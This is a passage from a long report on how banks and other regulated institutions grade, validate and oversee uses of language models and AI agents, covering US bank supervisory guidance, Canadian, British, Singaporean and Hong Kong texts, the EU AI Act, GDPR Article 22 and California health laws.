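A bank can't assess a language model's conceptual soundness in the usual way, because it can't inspect the vendor's training data in any detail and no theory connects the billions of numbers inside the model to the wording of a particular letter. The Federal Reserve accepts that, for some models, comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory. Validators can still check whether the workflow makes sense. For instance, if the software never gives the model the investigation file, even a good model can't reliably state why the bank refused the claim.

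The 2011 guidance calls for validation after any material change to a model, which assumes that someone tells the bank about the change. Abraham and Bucknall documented that vendors sometimes replace a language model without changing its name. Three hundred clean drafts are evidence only about the version that wrote them, so the bank should keep those cases and rerun them whenever the vendor announces a new version, and periodically even if it announces nothing.

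In the older guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that banks should "validate their own use of vendor products", relying more on sensitivity tests and comparisons where the vendor keeps the workings secret. The bank can run sensitivity tests on the complaint tool by rewording a customer's complaint without changing the facts, or by changing one fact that ought to alter the letter. It also needs a plan for when the vendor retires the model.

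### Why the use case gets the grade

With a conventional model, it rarely matters whether the bank grades the model or its use, because developers build the model for a stated purpose and people generally use it only for that purpose. Under the guidance, applying a model built for other loans to mortgages is an extension that needs new analysis.

*The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks hurrying to understand the risks of general language models, which can serve many purposes. If the invented bank uses the same model for all four of its graded uses, from the meeting summaries in Tier 1 to the payment agent in Tier 4, a single inventory entry for the model can't have a tier that suits every use.

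A single validation is also not enough for a model with several uses. A model may summarize meetings well and still treat a forged message about a supplier's bank details as genuine. Neither testing its summaries nor running a general benchmark would reveal that weakness.

The inventory therefore needs an entry for each use case. Two of the bank's might look like this.

| Illustrative entry | Meeting summaries | Complaint replies |
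|---|---|---|
| Tier | 1 | 3 |
| What the model sees | Meeting transcript | Complaint, account record, investigation file, logged decision |
| Permitted use | Notes for people who attended | Writing up a decision already made |
| Outside the limits | Board minutes, disciplinary hearings | Deciding whether a claim is valid |
| Evidence before launch | 50 summaries, marked by people who attended | 300 past cases, marked for amount, reason and notice of rights |
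| Retest after | A new model version | A new version, new instructions or a change in the files supplied |

The 2011 guidance already called for banks to give any variation of a model that needed its own validation a separate inventory entry, cross-referenced to the other variations. Changing a language model's instructions or source files can be enough to create such a variation.

The bank should still keep its list of models. Both versions of the guidance recommend looking at risk in aggregate, including when several models share an assumption or data source. Here four use cases share one vendor. If an update makes the model worse at reading tables, it may damage the credit memos and the complaint replies in the same week, and two separate entries would make these look like unrelated problems. The bank needs to be able to look up every use that depends on a given model version.

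A general-purpose assistant is hard to grade when every employee can use it, because the bank can't list everything people might type into it. The bank can register the assistant for a few low-tier uses, such as rewording an internal email, and require a separate registration before anyone uses it on work that affects a customer. This rule is easy to break and hard to enforce, so the bank may also have to block the assistant's access to customer files.

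### Whether model risk management reduces losses

There appears to be no published study of whether banks that manage model risk well lose less money than those that manage it badly. This is surprising, since SR 11-7 is fifteen years old and banks have spent so much on complying with it.

Most existing claims about the benefits of model risk management come from people in the business. McKinsey's *The evolution of model risk management* states that it can save millions in modeling costs and make profits somewhat less volatile. The paper describes a global bank whose capital budget for models rose from €7 million to €51 million in four years, which makes savings on modeling costs plausible. The example doesn't show how much a bank loses through bad models with and without the controls.

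A good study of whether these controls reduce losses would be hard to do. The guidance reached the large banks all at once, leaving few similar banks for comparison. The banks with the most elaborate controls also tend to have the most complex models, so a simple comparison could make the controls look harmful. Large losses are rare and usually have several causes, as JPMorgan's did, and losses that a validator prevented don't appear in any bank's accounts.

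Researchers may learn little about the guidance's effect by comparing banks just above the $30 billion level with banks just below it, because the two groups may behave much the same. The level only indicates where the guidance is most relevant, and banks on either side face no criticism for departing from the guidance.

In the London Whale case, a large bank had reviewers, a procedure and a written warning about the weakness that later mattered, but still approved the model. The case doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show how many other models the same reviewers stopped.

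Banks could collect better evidence about their own validators. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for cases in which validation led to a change in a model or its use. If validators have approved 200 use cases and never changed or rejected one, they are probably not challenging them effectively. A long record of changes would be more encouraging, but the bank would still need to compare error rates before and after the changes to know whether they helped.

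## What bank supervisors say about generative AI

By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine bank examination, even though their new guidance on models excluded generative AI. Tolomia (2026) takes this from a Reuters report that cites three people with knowledge of the matter. Examiners focused on higher-risk functions such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. They were mainly gathering facts and didn't mandate specific practices. Banks therefore had to explain their controls without a public document showing what examiners looked for.

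Two guides for examiners later filled part of that gap. A group of state supervisors published one in September, and the OCC published the other on 4 November.

### The OCC's framework

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 2026) helps examiners review how banks use AI in ordinary business, from credit decisions to customer service. A footnote defines super intelligence as the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term follows an executive order that appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October. It is not limited to machines that outthink people, and it includes the invented bank's tool for drafting complaint replies.

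The framework mostly concerns generative AI and agents. For other AI models, the OCC refers examiners to the April guidance on model risk.

Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A use with serious consequences may call for less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The OCC adds that a bank may classify uses by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the transfer of agency (roughly, how much deciding or acting the bank hands over to the software), rather than by how sophisticated the technology is.

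The OCC compares a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions with a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The simple agent could be riskier. Suppose the invented bank has a short program that pays any invoice under $5,000 if the supplier's name is on an approved list. Anyone can read its rules, but it would still pay a fraudster who sends an invoice in a listed supplier's name with different account details. An advanced model that drafts internal memos may make subtler mistakes, but somebody has to read a memo and act on it before a mistake does any harm.

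The April guidance covers neither system, because it excludes both generative AI and software that only follows fixed rules. If the bank built its inventory from that guidance alone, it would leave out the payment program.

Morrison Foerster lists nine factors a bank could consider when classifying a use: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, the impact on customers and finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, permission scope and interdependencies. The invented bank's six-factor grid covers the first four fairly well but omits permission scope, meaning which systems and accounts the software can reach. This matters for the payment agent, because an agent that can debit one account is much less dangerous than one that can debit them all. The nine factors don't include how long an error goes unnoticed, which was the main reason to worry about the credit memos.

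The grade also partly reflects the technology, because explainability, one of the factors on the list, depends heavily on the kind of model the bank uses. Two tools that do the same job could therefore get different grades.

If a bank counts human oversight as a grading factor, its grading can become circular, as it can under the FDA's method, because a control that the tier requires could lower the tier. The same remedy applies, and the bank can also separately record the risk that remains once the tier's controls are in place.

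The framework also covers the choice between a human in the loop, who approves each output or action, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, that choice may depend on factors such as the use's potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume.

High volume can be a reason for either more or less human review, and the OCC leaves that trade-off to judgment. The invented bank can easily have someone approve each of its 80 payments a month. Approving each of its 2,000 meeting summaries would be impractical, but a fault in the summaries would also spread much further before anyone monitoring them noticed it.

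The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework. According to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, which makes the document an example of keeping a human in the loop.

Several of the sixteen components cover what a bank might document or test. Before launch and after any material change, a bank may document what the system should and shouldn't do, who can start it, which data it can access, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The invented bank's inventory entries for meeting summaries and complaint replies don't state who may start the tool or what would make the bank switch it off.

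Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Monthly accuracy could be 99% even if one forged message cost a business customer $400,000. For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also test in advance whether it can detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system and keep operating without it. The same component also covers outside agents that reach the bank through its own channels, such as a customer's software assistant that files a dispute on her behalf.

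The framework ends with an illustrative method for assigning tiers (section 3.1) and definitions of the tiers (section 3.2). A bank comparing its tiers with the OCC's should work directly from those sections. It doesn't need to renumber its tiers to match, because the OCC offers its own only as an illustration.

### What an examiner's guide asks of a bank

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no requirements for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess their own AI or risk management. Examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank doesn't have to define a separate risk appetite for it. For example, if a drafting tool leaves out a legal notice, the bank should manage that along with its other compliance risks.

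The document will probably carry more weight than its wording suggests. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't legally binding. They have reason to, since they can now see what an examiner may ask. The risk is that banks will treat it as a checklist, as many came to do with the 2011 model guidance.

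A bank can use the framework to prepare its answers to examiners without adopting every suggestion in it. The bank needs to be able to name who can suspend the payment agent, for example. If an examiner asks why nobody reviews meeting summaries, the bank can point to the risk grade it gave that use, and the framework doesn't rule out that answer.

It is less certain how hard examiners will press. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reported that in August the two agencies finalized standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks. A wrongful refusal of $180 is not a material financial risk to a bank, so examiners might give the complaint replies little attention even if the replies are unfair to customers. The law on disputed transfers still applies. The OCC acknowledges that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, though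 it can make breaches harder to detect.

The OCC also intends to update the framework regularly. A bank that refers to it in its own rules should give the date of the version it used.

### The state supervisors' guide

The OCC supervises national banks, but most American banks have a state charter. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, not by assets, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The very largest American banks have national charters.

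In September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella group published a list of questions examiners may ask about AI and documents they may request, along with risk tiers they may use. Each state agency runs its own examinations and decides how to use the material. A state-chartered bank should ask its agency whether examiners have adopted the tiers before it maps its use cases onto them.

A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, whose examiners aren't bound by the OCC's framework. A state bank and a national bank with the same complaint tool could therefore face different questions about it. But both can prepare by gathering the same evidence about what the tool does, what happens when it is wrong, who checks it and how often those checks find a problem.

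### Supervisors in Canada, Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

Four supervisors abroad have published texts that bear on the same questions. The texts are not statutes, but each sets out or proposes what its supervisor expects of banks, which the OCC expressly declined to do. All four date from November 2025 or earlier, so a bank should check whether its supervisor has made revisions since.

| Text | Status and force | Are language models covered? | How tiers are set | When a person must approve |
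|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Issued November 2026; a guide for examiners that sets no expectations for banks | Yes, mainly generative AI and agents | Consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight | No fixed point; more direct oversight as consequences grow |
| Canada: OSFI Guideline E-23 | Final text September 2025, effective 1 May 2027; a supervisory expectation | Yes, through a broad definition that includes AI | Each institution rates its models on financial and other factors, including autonomy and customer impact | Before a model goes into use; no general rule for each output |
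| UK: PRA SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024; a supervisory expectation | Probably, though the text has no separate rules for them | Materiality and complexity | Before a model goes into use; no general rule for each output |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines on AI risk management | Proposed November 2025; guidelines, not binding law | Yes, including generative AI and agents | Impact, complexity and reliance | Oversight in proportion to risk |
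| Hong Kong: HKMA circular on generative AI | Issued August 2024; a supervisory expectation | Yes, in customer-facing uses | No set tiers; controls in proportion to risk | A person keeps control of decisions in the early stage of deployment |

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks and insurers. Unlike the American agencies, it includes AI in its guidance on model risk, Guideline E-23. The guideline defines a model as any application of theory, judgment or statistics, including AI methods, that turns input data into results. That definition is broad enough to include a tool that drafts letters. As of late 2026, Canadian institutions are preparing for the May 2027 compliance deadline.

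E-23 lets each institution design its own rating, provided the rating reflects both quantitative factors, such as portfolio size, and qualitative ones. The rating determines how much validation and monitoring the model gets. The invented bank's grid would be a reasonable start, since autonomy and customer impact are both relevant factors.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its statement SS1/23 applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It resembles the 2011 American guidance, with one difference that is important for language models. The American guidance required a model's output to be quantitative, while the PRA accepts output that is "quantitative or qualitative". Text such as a complaint letter can therefore count as model output under the PRA's definition.

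The PRA's grading also departs from the OCC's principle because British banks tier their models by complexity as well as materiality. For AI, the assessment of complexity may include how well people can interpret the model. Of the OCC's two systems, the sophisticated drafting tool would score low on materiality and high on complexity, while the simple payment program might not count as a model at all. The PRA does ask banks to consider similar controls for fixed rules that materially affect decisions, but only if the rules are also complex, and a short list of approved suppliers isn't.

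A complex model is harder to test, which is a good reason to spend more on validating it. But complexity is a poor guide to which outputs need a reviewer, because the consequences of a wrong output depend little on how complex the model is. A bank could use complexity to decide how much testing to do before launch, and the consequences of an error to decide which outputs need review afterwards.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed that financial institutions assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. Reliance is similar to the OCC's transfer of agency and the FDA's model influence. MAS took comments until 31 January 2026 and proposed a one-year transition after the final version. The guidelines don't carry penalties, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. The final wording may differ from the proposal,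 so it would be sensible for a bank in Singapore to confirm it before setting its tiers.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) comes closest of the four to writing a gating rule. Its August 2024 circular extends 2019 consumer protection principles to generative AI that banks use with customers. In the early stage of deployment, the HKMA wants a human in the loop so that outputs are accurate and don't mislead. Where practicable, a bank should also let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene. Otherwise, it should let them request a review of the decision.

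The Canadian and British texts differ in that they cover models rather than single outputs. People approve a model, which then runs within its limits. A bank could satisfy that part of either text and still have no rule about who reads the letter before it goes out. For the complaint replies, a Hong Kong bank would start with a person approving every draft and would need a reason to stop, while a bank in Toronto or London would have to derive the same control from its own rating of the tool.

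The circular doesn't specify how long the early stage lasts. The hypothetical bank could set its own end point, such as 300 consecutive drafts in which reviewers find no harmful error, the same number it tests before launch. A fixed date would be a worse choice, since six months can pass without anyone properly checking the tool's work.

### The dispute over the American approach

In July, Campbell (2026, *Bowman*) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favors lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. In an earlier speech quoted by the software vendor Tandem (2026), she said that supervisory guidance "should not be a barrier" to banks adopting new tools.

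There is a good case for this view. If supervisors demanded full validation of every language model, the invented bank would have to validate even the model it uses for Tier 1 meeting summaries. The cost would burden small banks most, and some would probably go without useful tools. Detailed guidance also goes out of date quickly. Guidance written in early 2023 would have covered chatbots but been little help with agents that send payments.

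Some supporters of strong supervision also doubt that banks need new rules. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. On this view, the exclusion in April matters less than it seems, because examiners could still ask about language models.

Critics reply that it isn't enough for a bank to know that an examiner might ask questions. A commentary in American Banker argues that the April guidance doesn't settle who governs AI agents, and that the work falls to every existing function, from procurement to internal audit. It asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. The PRA partly addresses this by asking banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, but one executive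 can hardly follow every agent.

Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators think the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must face the risks anyway. That is sound advice, but the April guidance gave banks nothing to follow on generative AI, so a cautious bank and a careless one can both claim to have followed it. Banks also can't learn much from each other's examinations, because the findings are confidential.

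State attorneys general want Congress to act, and in September they warned it that AI threatens the financial system. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

In April, the federal agencies promised a request for information on AI that could have helped them learn what banks need, but there is no clear sign that they have issued it.

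The OCC's framework partly answers the critics' complaint. A national bank now knows which features of a use are likely to interest an examiner, and it has a published argument for applying lighter controls to meeting summaries. It still doesn't know how much control is enough, because the OCC chose not to set a standard. The framework also doesn't bind the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

The two sides disagree less about the extremes than their language suggests. Hardly anyone wants a validation team for meeting summaries, and it would be strange to call an agent that can lose $400,000 low-risk. Uses in the middle, such as the complaint replies, are harder to classify because they pose little risk to the bank's finances but a good deal more to customers. Lighter rules for low-risk uses would help a bank's rule-writers only after someone had decided whether to count customers' losses as well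 as the bank's.

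## What laws outside banking require before an output is used

American bank supervisors mostly let each bank decide who checks an output before anyone uses it. In other fields, lawmakers and regulators sometimes decide this themselves. They may bar language models from some work entirely, reserve a decision for a qualified person, waive another duty once a person has reviewed the output, or put a tool in a lower risk class because it only does preparatory work. Some of these rules also apply to banks, because Europe's general rules on AI and personal data cover lending to individuals.

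### A ban in medicine manufacturing

The European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice sets the standards that drug factories have to meet. In July 2025, regulators proposed adding Annex 22, which covers AI. The draft would allow only models with fixed parameters that always give the same output for the same input, and would explicitly bar generative AI from critical applications, according to Drapeau's *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026).

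A language model couldn't be used for critical work, which is work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For example, it couldn't help decide whether a batch of tablets is fit for sale. It could still draft a training leaflet, as long as qualified staff took responsibility for the result.

The ban is not in force and may never be. At a February 2026 meeting, the EU's medicines agency reported about 1,300 public comments on the draft and expected a final text by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency is reassessing the exclusion of generative AI and scheduled a summer workshop on the annex. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on 19 October, still treated the text as a draft, and there is no sign of a final version since.

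Dropping the ban might change less than manufacturers hope. Drapeau points out that other requirements in the draft fit language models badly. For example, a manufacturer would have to prove that its test cases were independent of the training data, but it usually doesn't know what the vendor trained the model on.

A ban, unlike review, doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, but it excludes a model no matter how well the model performs.

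### Decisions that a person has to make

California lets health insurers use AI, but only a licensed physician or other licensed professional "who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may deny or modify a request for coverage on the grounds that the treatment is medically unnecessary. This rule comes from the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025.

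Suppose a model compares a request for a knee scan with the insurer's criteria and drafts a refusal. A clinician has to make the decision, and an eye specialist probably isn't competent to make it. The clinician also has to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances. An auditor can check whether the clinician opened the patient's record, because a clinician who never did can't have considered what was in it.

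*A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024) notes that AI tools may still assist with the review. It is less clear whether a tool may approve a request by itself. The law forbids a tool to deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity, which suggests that approvals are allowed. But another sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) calls the statute "both prescriptive and vague". An insurer that wants automatic approvals should get legal advice first.

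The US federal government takes a broader approach with its own agencies. In 2025, Vought, the director of the White House budget office, set rules for "high-impact" AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually called M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

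A model's summary is probably a principal basis for a benefits decision if the official reads little else, but probably not if the official works through the whole file and uses the summary as an index. The memorandum allows a high-impact finding "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't avoid that classification just by adding a reviewer, and the grading doesn't become circular.

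High-impact uses need testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators, suitable human oversight, a route to appeal where appropriate, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The impact assessment must be reviewed by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system. None of this requires a person to approve each output. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm and so can't wait for approval.

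Agencies can avoid some of these duties. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. An agency can also conclude that a use isn't high-impact.

Some agencies used the last option when the compliance deadline arrived on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.

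Reclassifying an office assistant may well be correct, since few officials base a decision about someone's rights mainly on what Copilot writes. But the timing is awkward, and an outsider can't tell from a changed label in an inventory which facts changed. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, such as deciding eligibility for benefits. An official who determines that a listed use is not high-impact must document the reasons, and the agency must publish a summary. An institution could sensibly ask for the same documentation and published summary whenever anyone lowers a tier shortly before its controls take effect.

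### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system.

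The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires an institution using such a system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior clerk who is not allowed to overturn a recommendation lacks the authority. Even a senior manager who has the authority arguably lacks the support if they must approve 400 cases in a morning.

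These articles don't specify how closely overseers must watch most high-risk systems, so a human on the loop could be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, access to public benefits and judging the creditworthiness of individuals, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

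The Act will cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that launches a credit tool in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Replacing the language model inside the tool might count as a significant change, but the amendment doesn't settle that.

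### Review that removes a label

Since January 2025, California has required health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices to include a disclaimer and explain how to contact a person when they use generative AI to send patients clinical information. The California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024), which sets this requirement, exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills, as Morgan Lewis notes in *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

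A clinic can therefore send a drafted message about test results without review if it labels the message, or unlabelled after a clinician reviews it. The Medical Board of California (2024) describes the exemption for reviewed messages as covering written communications, so a clinic shouldn't assume it covers an automated phone call.

Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, an institution that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated. The duty does not apply if the text has been through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. For example, a city council that publishes a model's summary of flood risks must label it as AI-generated unless an editor reviews the summary and the council takes editorial responsibility for it.

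Unlike the high-risk duties, the duty in Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendment gave existing systems until 2 December to comply with a separate rule requiring providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form, but that extension does not cover Article 50(4).

The reasoning behind both exemptions is sound enough. If a doctor has checked a message and takes responsibility for it, the patient may not need to know that a model drafted it. And if every message carried a label, patients couldn't use the label to tell which messages had been checked.

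AB 3030 lets a clinic drop the label from a message that a clinician has reviewed, but it doesn't specify how long the review should take or what the clinician must compare the message with. The patient benefits only if the review is done well. Suppose a clinic sends 200 drafted messages a day. Reading them properly, at two minutes each, takes nearly seven hours of a clinician's time. At ten seconds each, it takes about 33 minutes. The clinic will drop the label in either case.

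A cursory review may leave the patient worse off than no review. A message that no clinician has read comes with a warning and a way to reach a person. After a ten-second glance, it can go out without either, with its errors intact, and look like the doctor's own words. The clinician remains professionally responsible for the message, which deters careless review where mistakes come to light, but patients who don't know that AI wrote it are less likely to look for mistakes.

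A clinic can remove much of the temptation to falsely claim review by keeping the AI notice on reviewed messages too, which the law allows. The notice could say that AI drafted the message and a named clinician checked it. The clinic would then gain only saved time from a false claim, and its own rules have to address that. The AI Act already separates disclosure from review for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Once the Act's duties for these uses start, deployers will have to tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them, even if a person reviews every case.

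### A lower class for preparatory work

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system whose use is listed in Annex III from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must be intended to do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

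In hiring, for example, a model that corrects the grammar of a rejection letter is improving completed work, because the recruiter has already decided. A model that sorts applications by job title is probably doing a narrow procedural task. A model that reads each CV and writes "strong candidate, limited leadership experience" may also seem preparatory, because a recruiter will read its notes and make the decision.

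That last model would almost certainly not qualify, because the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance or economic situation. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that this rule matters enormously for hiring and credit. A tool that copies an applicant's income into a form may qualify, while one that describes the applicant as a reliable payer probably doesn't.

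In May 2026 the European Commission published its reading of these provisions in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, having a person involved doesn't by itself take a listed use out of the high-risk class. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that the Commission wants all four conditions for the exemption to be read narrowly. The exemption also fails if a system forms part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A developer therefore can't split an agent into small preparatory steps and exempt each of them.

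The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission's target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Providers who use the exemption must still document their assessment and register the system in an EU database. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

The provider makes this assessment from the system's intended purpose, before it has seen how customers work. An institution that later uses the system for a high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties. A vendor's statement that its tool is "not high-risk" therefore covers only the uses the vendor had in mind, and the institution needs to compare them with its own.

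### When a score is already the decision

The EU's highest court has considered a similar argument about preparatory work under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution might assume that Article 22 doesn't apply if a person signs the final decision.

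The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes that assumption risky. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used statistical methods, not a language model, to calculate scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The agency explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

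The court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. On the third condition, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

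The judges concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. They rejected the view that the score was only a preparatory act, because that would have left a gap in the law. The applicant couldn't have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which wouldn't have counted as making a decision, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

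The court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody complains. An automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The institution must also provide safeguards, including a way for the person to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so an institution should check the current wording before relying on any of these exceptions.

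The ruling is narrower than some summaries suggest because, as the legal scholars' forum Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, its conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The case also involved two separate companies, and a bank that produces and uses its own score doesn't create quite the same gap. But European data protection authorities had already advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone able to change the decision. A bank whose staff sign whatever the model recommends would have a weak defence on either ground.

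A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove that staff are deferring, but a bank can test for it. Suppose the invented bank opens a German branch, where a language model rates applications for personal loans. Staff refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants with low ratings. The branch could give the same files to other lending officers with the ratings removed. If they refuse 970, the applications were mostly weak. If they refuse only 700, the rating probably accounts for about 280 of the refusals, and the branch would struggle to argue that its staff decide for themselves. (These figures are illustrative.)

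The same test would be useful for the bank's complaint replies if employees start reading the draft before they decide a claim. Losing $180 may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but the employee would still be deciding in name only.

### What triggers each rule

Each of these rules depends on some combination of the sector, the effect on a person, the kind of content and how much weight the output is given.

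| Rule | Trigger | Requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Sector: critical steps in making medicines | No generative AI | Draft, with the ban under reassessment |
| SB 1120 | Sector and effect: refusing or modifying care on medical grounds | A competent clinician decides | In force |
| M-25-21 | Weight and effect: principal basis for a significant decision by a federal agency | Testing, oversight, appeals and other practices | In force |
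| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use on a legal list, or in certain regulated products | Capable people oversee the system | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Weight: no material influence on a listed decision | Lower class, with documentation and registration | Starts with the high-risk duties |
| AB 3030 | Sector and content: clinical information for patients | A disclaimer, or a clinician's review | In force |
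| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Content: published text on matters of public interest | A label, or review with editorial responsibility | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Effect and weight: a significant decision that draws strongly on an automated output | An exception and safeguards | In force |

The rules that depend on how much weight an output carries in a decision use three different phrases, and no court has ranked them. "Materially influencing" a decision sounds like the easiest to satisfy and "a principal basis" the hardest, with "draws strongly" somewhere in between. An output that a lender reads alongside two other reports could materially influence the decision without being a principal basis for it. An institution that grades its uses by the American phrase, "a principal basis", may therefore miss some that European law covers.

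If a company in California runs both clinics and a health insurance plan, state law lets its clinics send an AI-written message unread as long as they label it. Extending that policy to the insurance plan would break SB 1120, which requires a clinician when the plan refuses care on medical grounds, even if the output is labeled. Requiring a clinician everywhere would satisfy both laws, but clinicians would then have less time for those refusals because they would also be reading routine messages that the clinics could lawfully label instead.

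The German branch faces a difficulty because different people make the classifications at different times. The vendor may sell its tool as a preparatory aid that only extracts figures from payslips, and that description could be accurate under Article 6(3) and remain so. But if lending officers then refuse everyone whose extracted income falls below a certain figure, without looking at anything else, the branch may be making automated decisions under the GDPR. It can't wait until December 2027 to deal with that, because Article 22 already applies.

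Where these rules overlap, the branch can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one, but it has to know that both apply. Its inventory entry for each use case could record whom the output affects, what else the decision-maker reads and how often staff depart from the output. The compliance team can check those facts against every law on the list, but an entry reading only "human in the loop: yes" would be enough for almost none of them.

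## Direct use: deciding which outputs may pass unchecked

Where no law requires a person to check an output, an institution has to decide whether checking is worth the cost. A bank's review of a complaint letter helps only if the letter is wrong and the reviewer notices. The bank doesn't know beforehand which letters are wrong, so it has to compare the average benefit of a review with its average cost.

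### The cost rule

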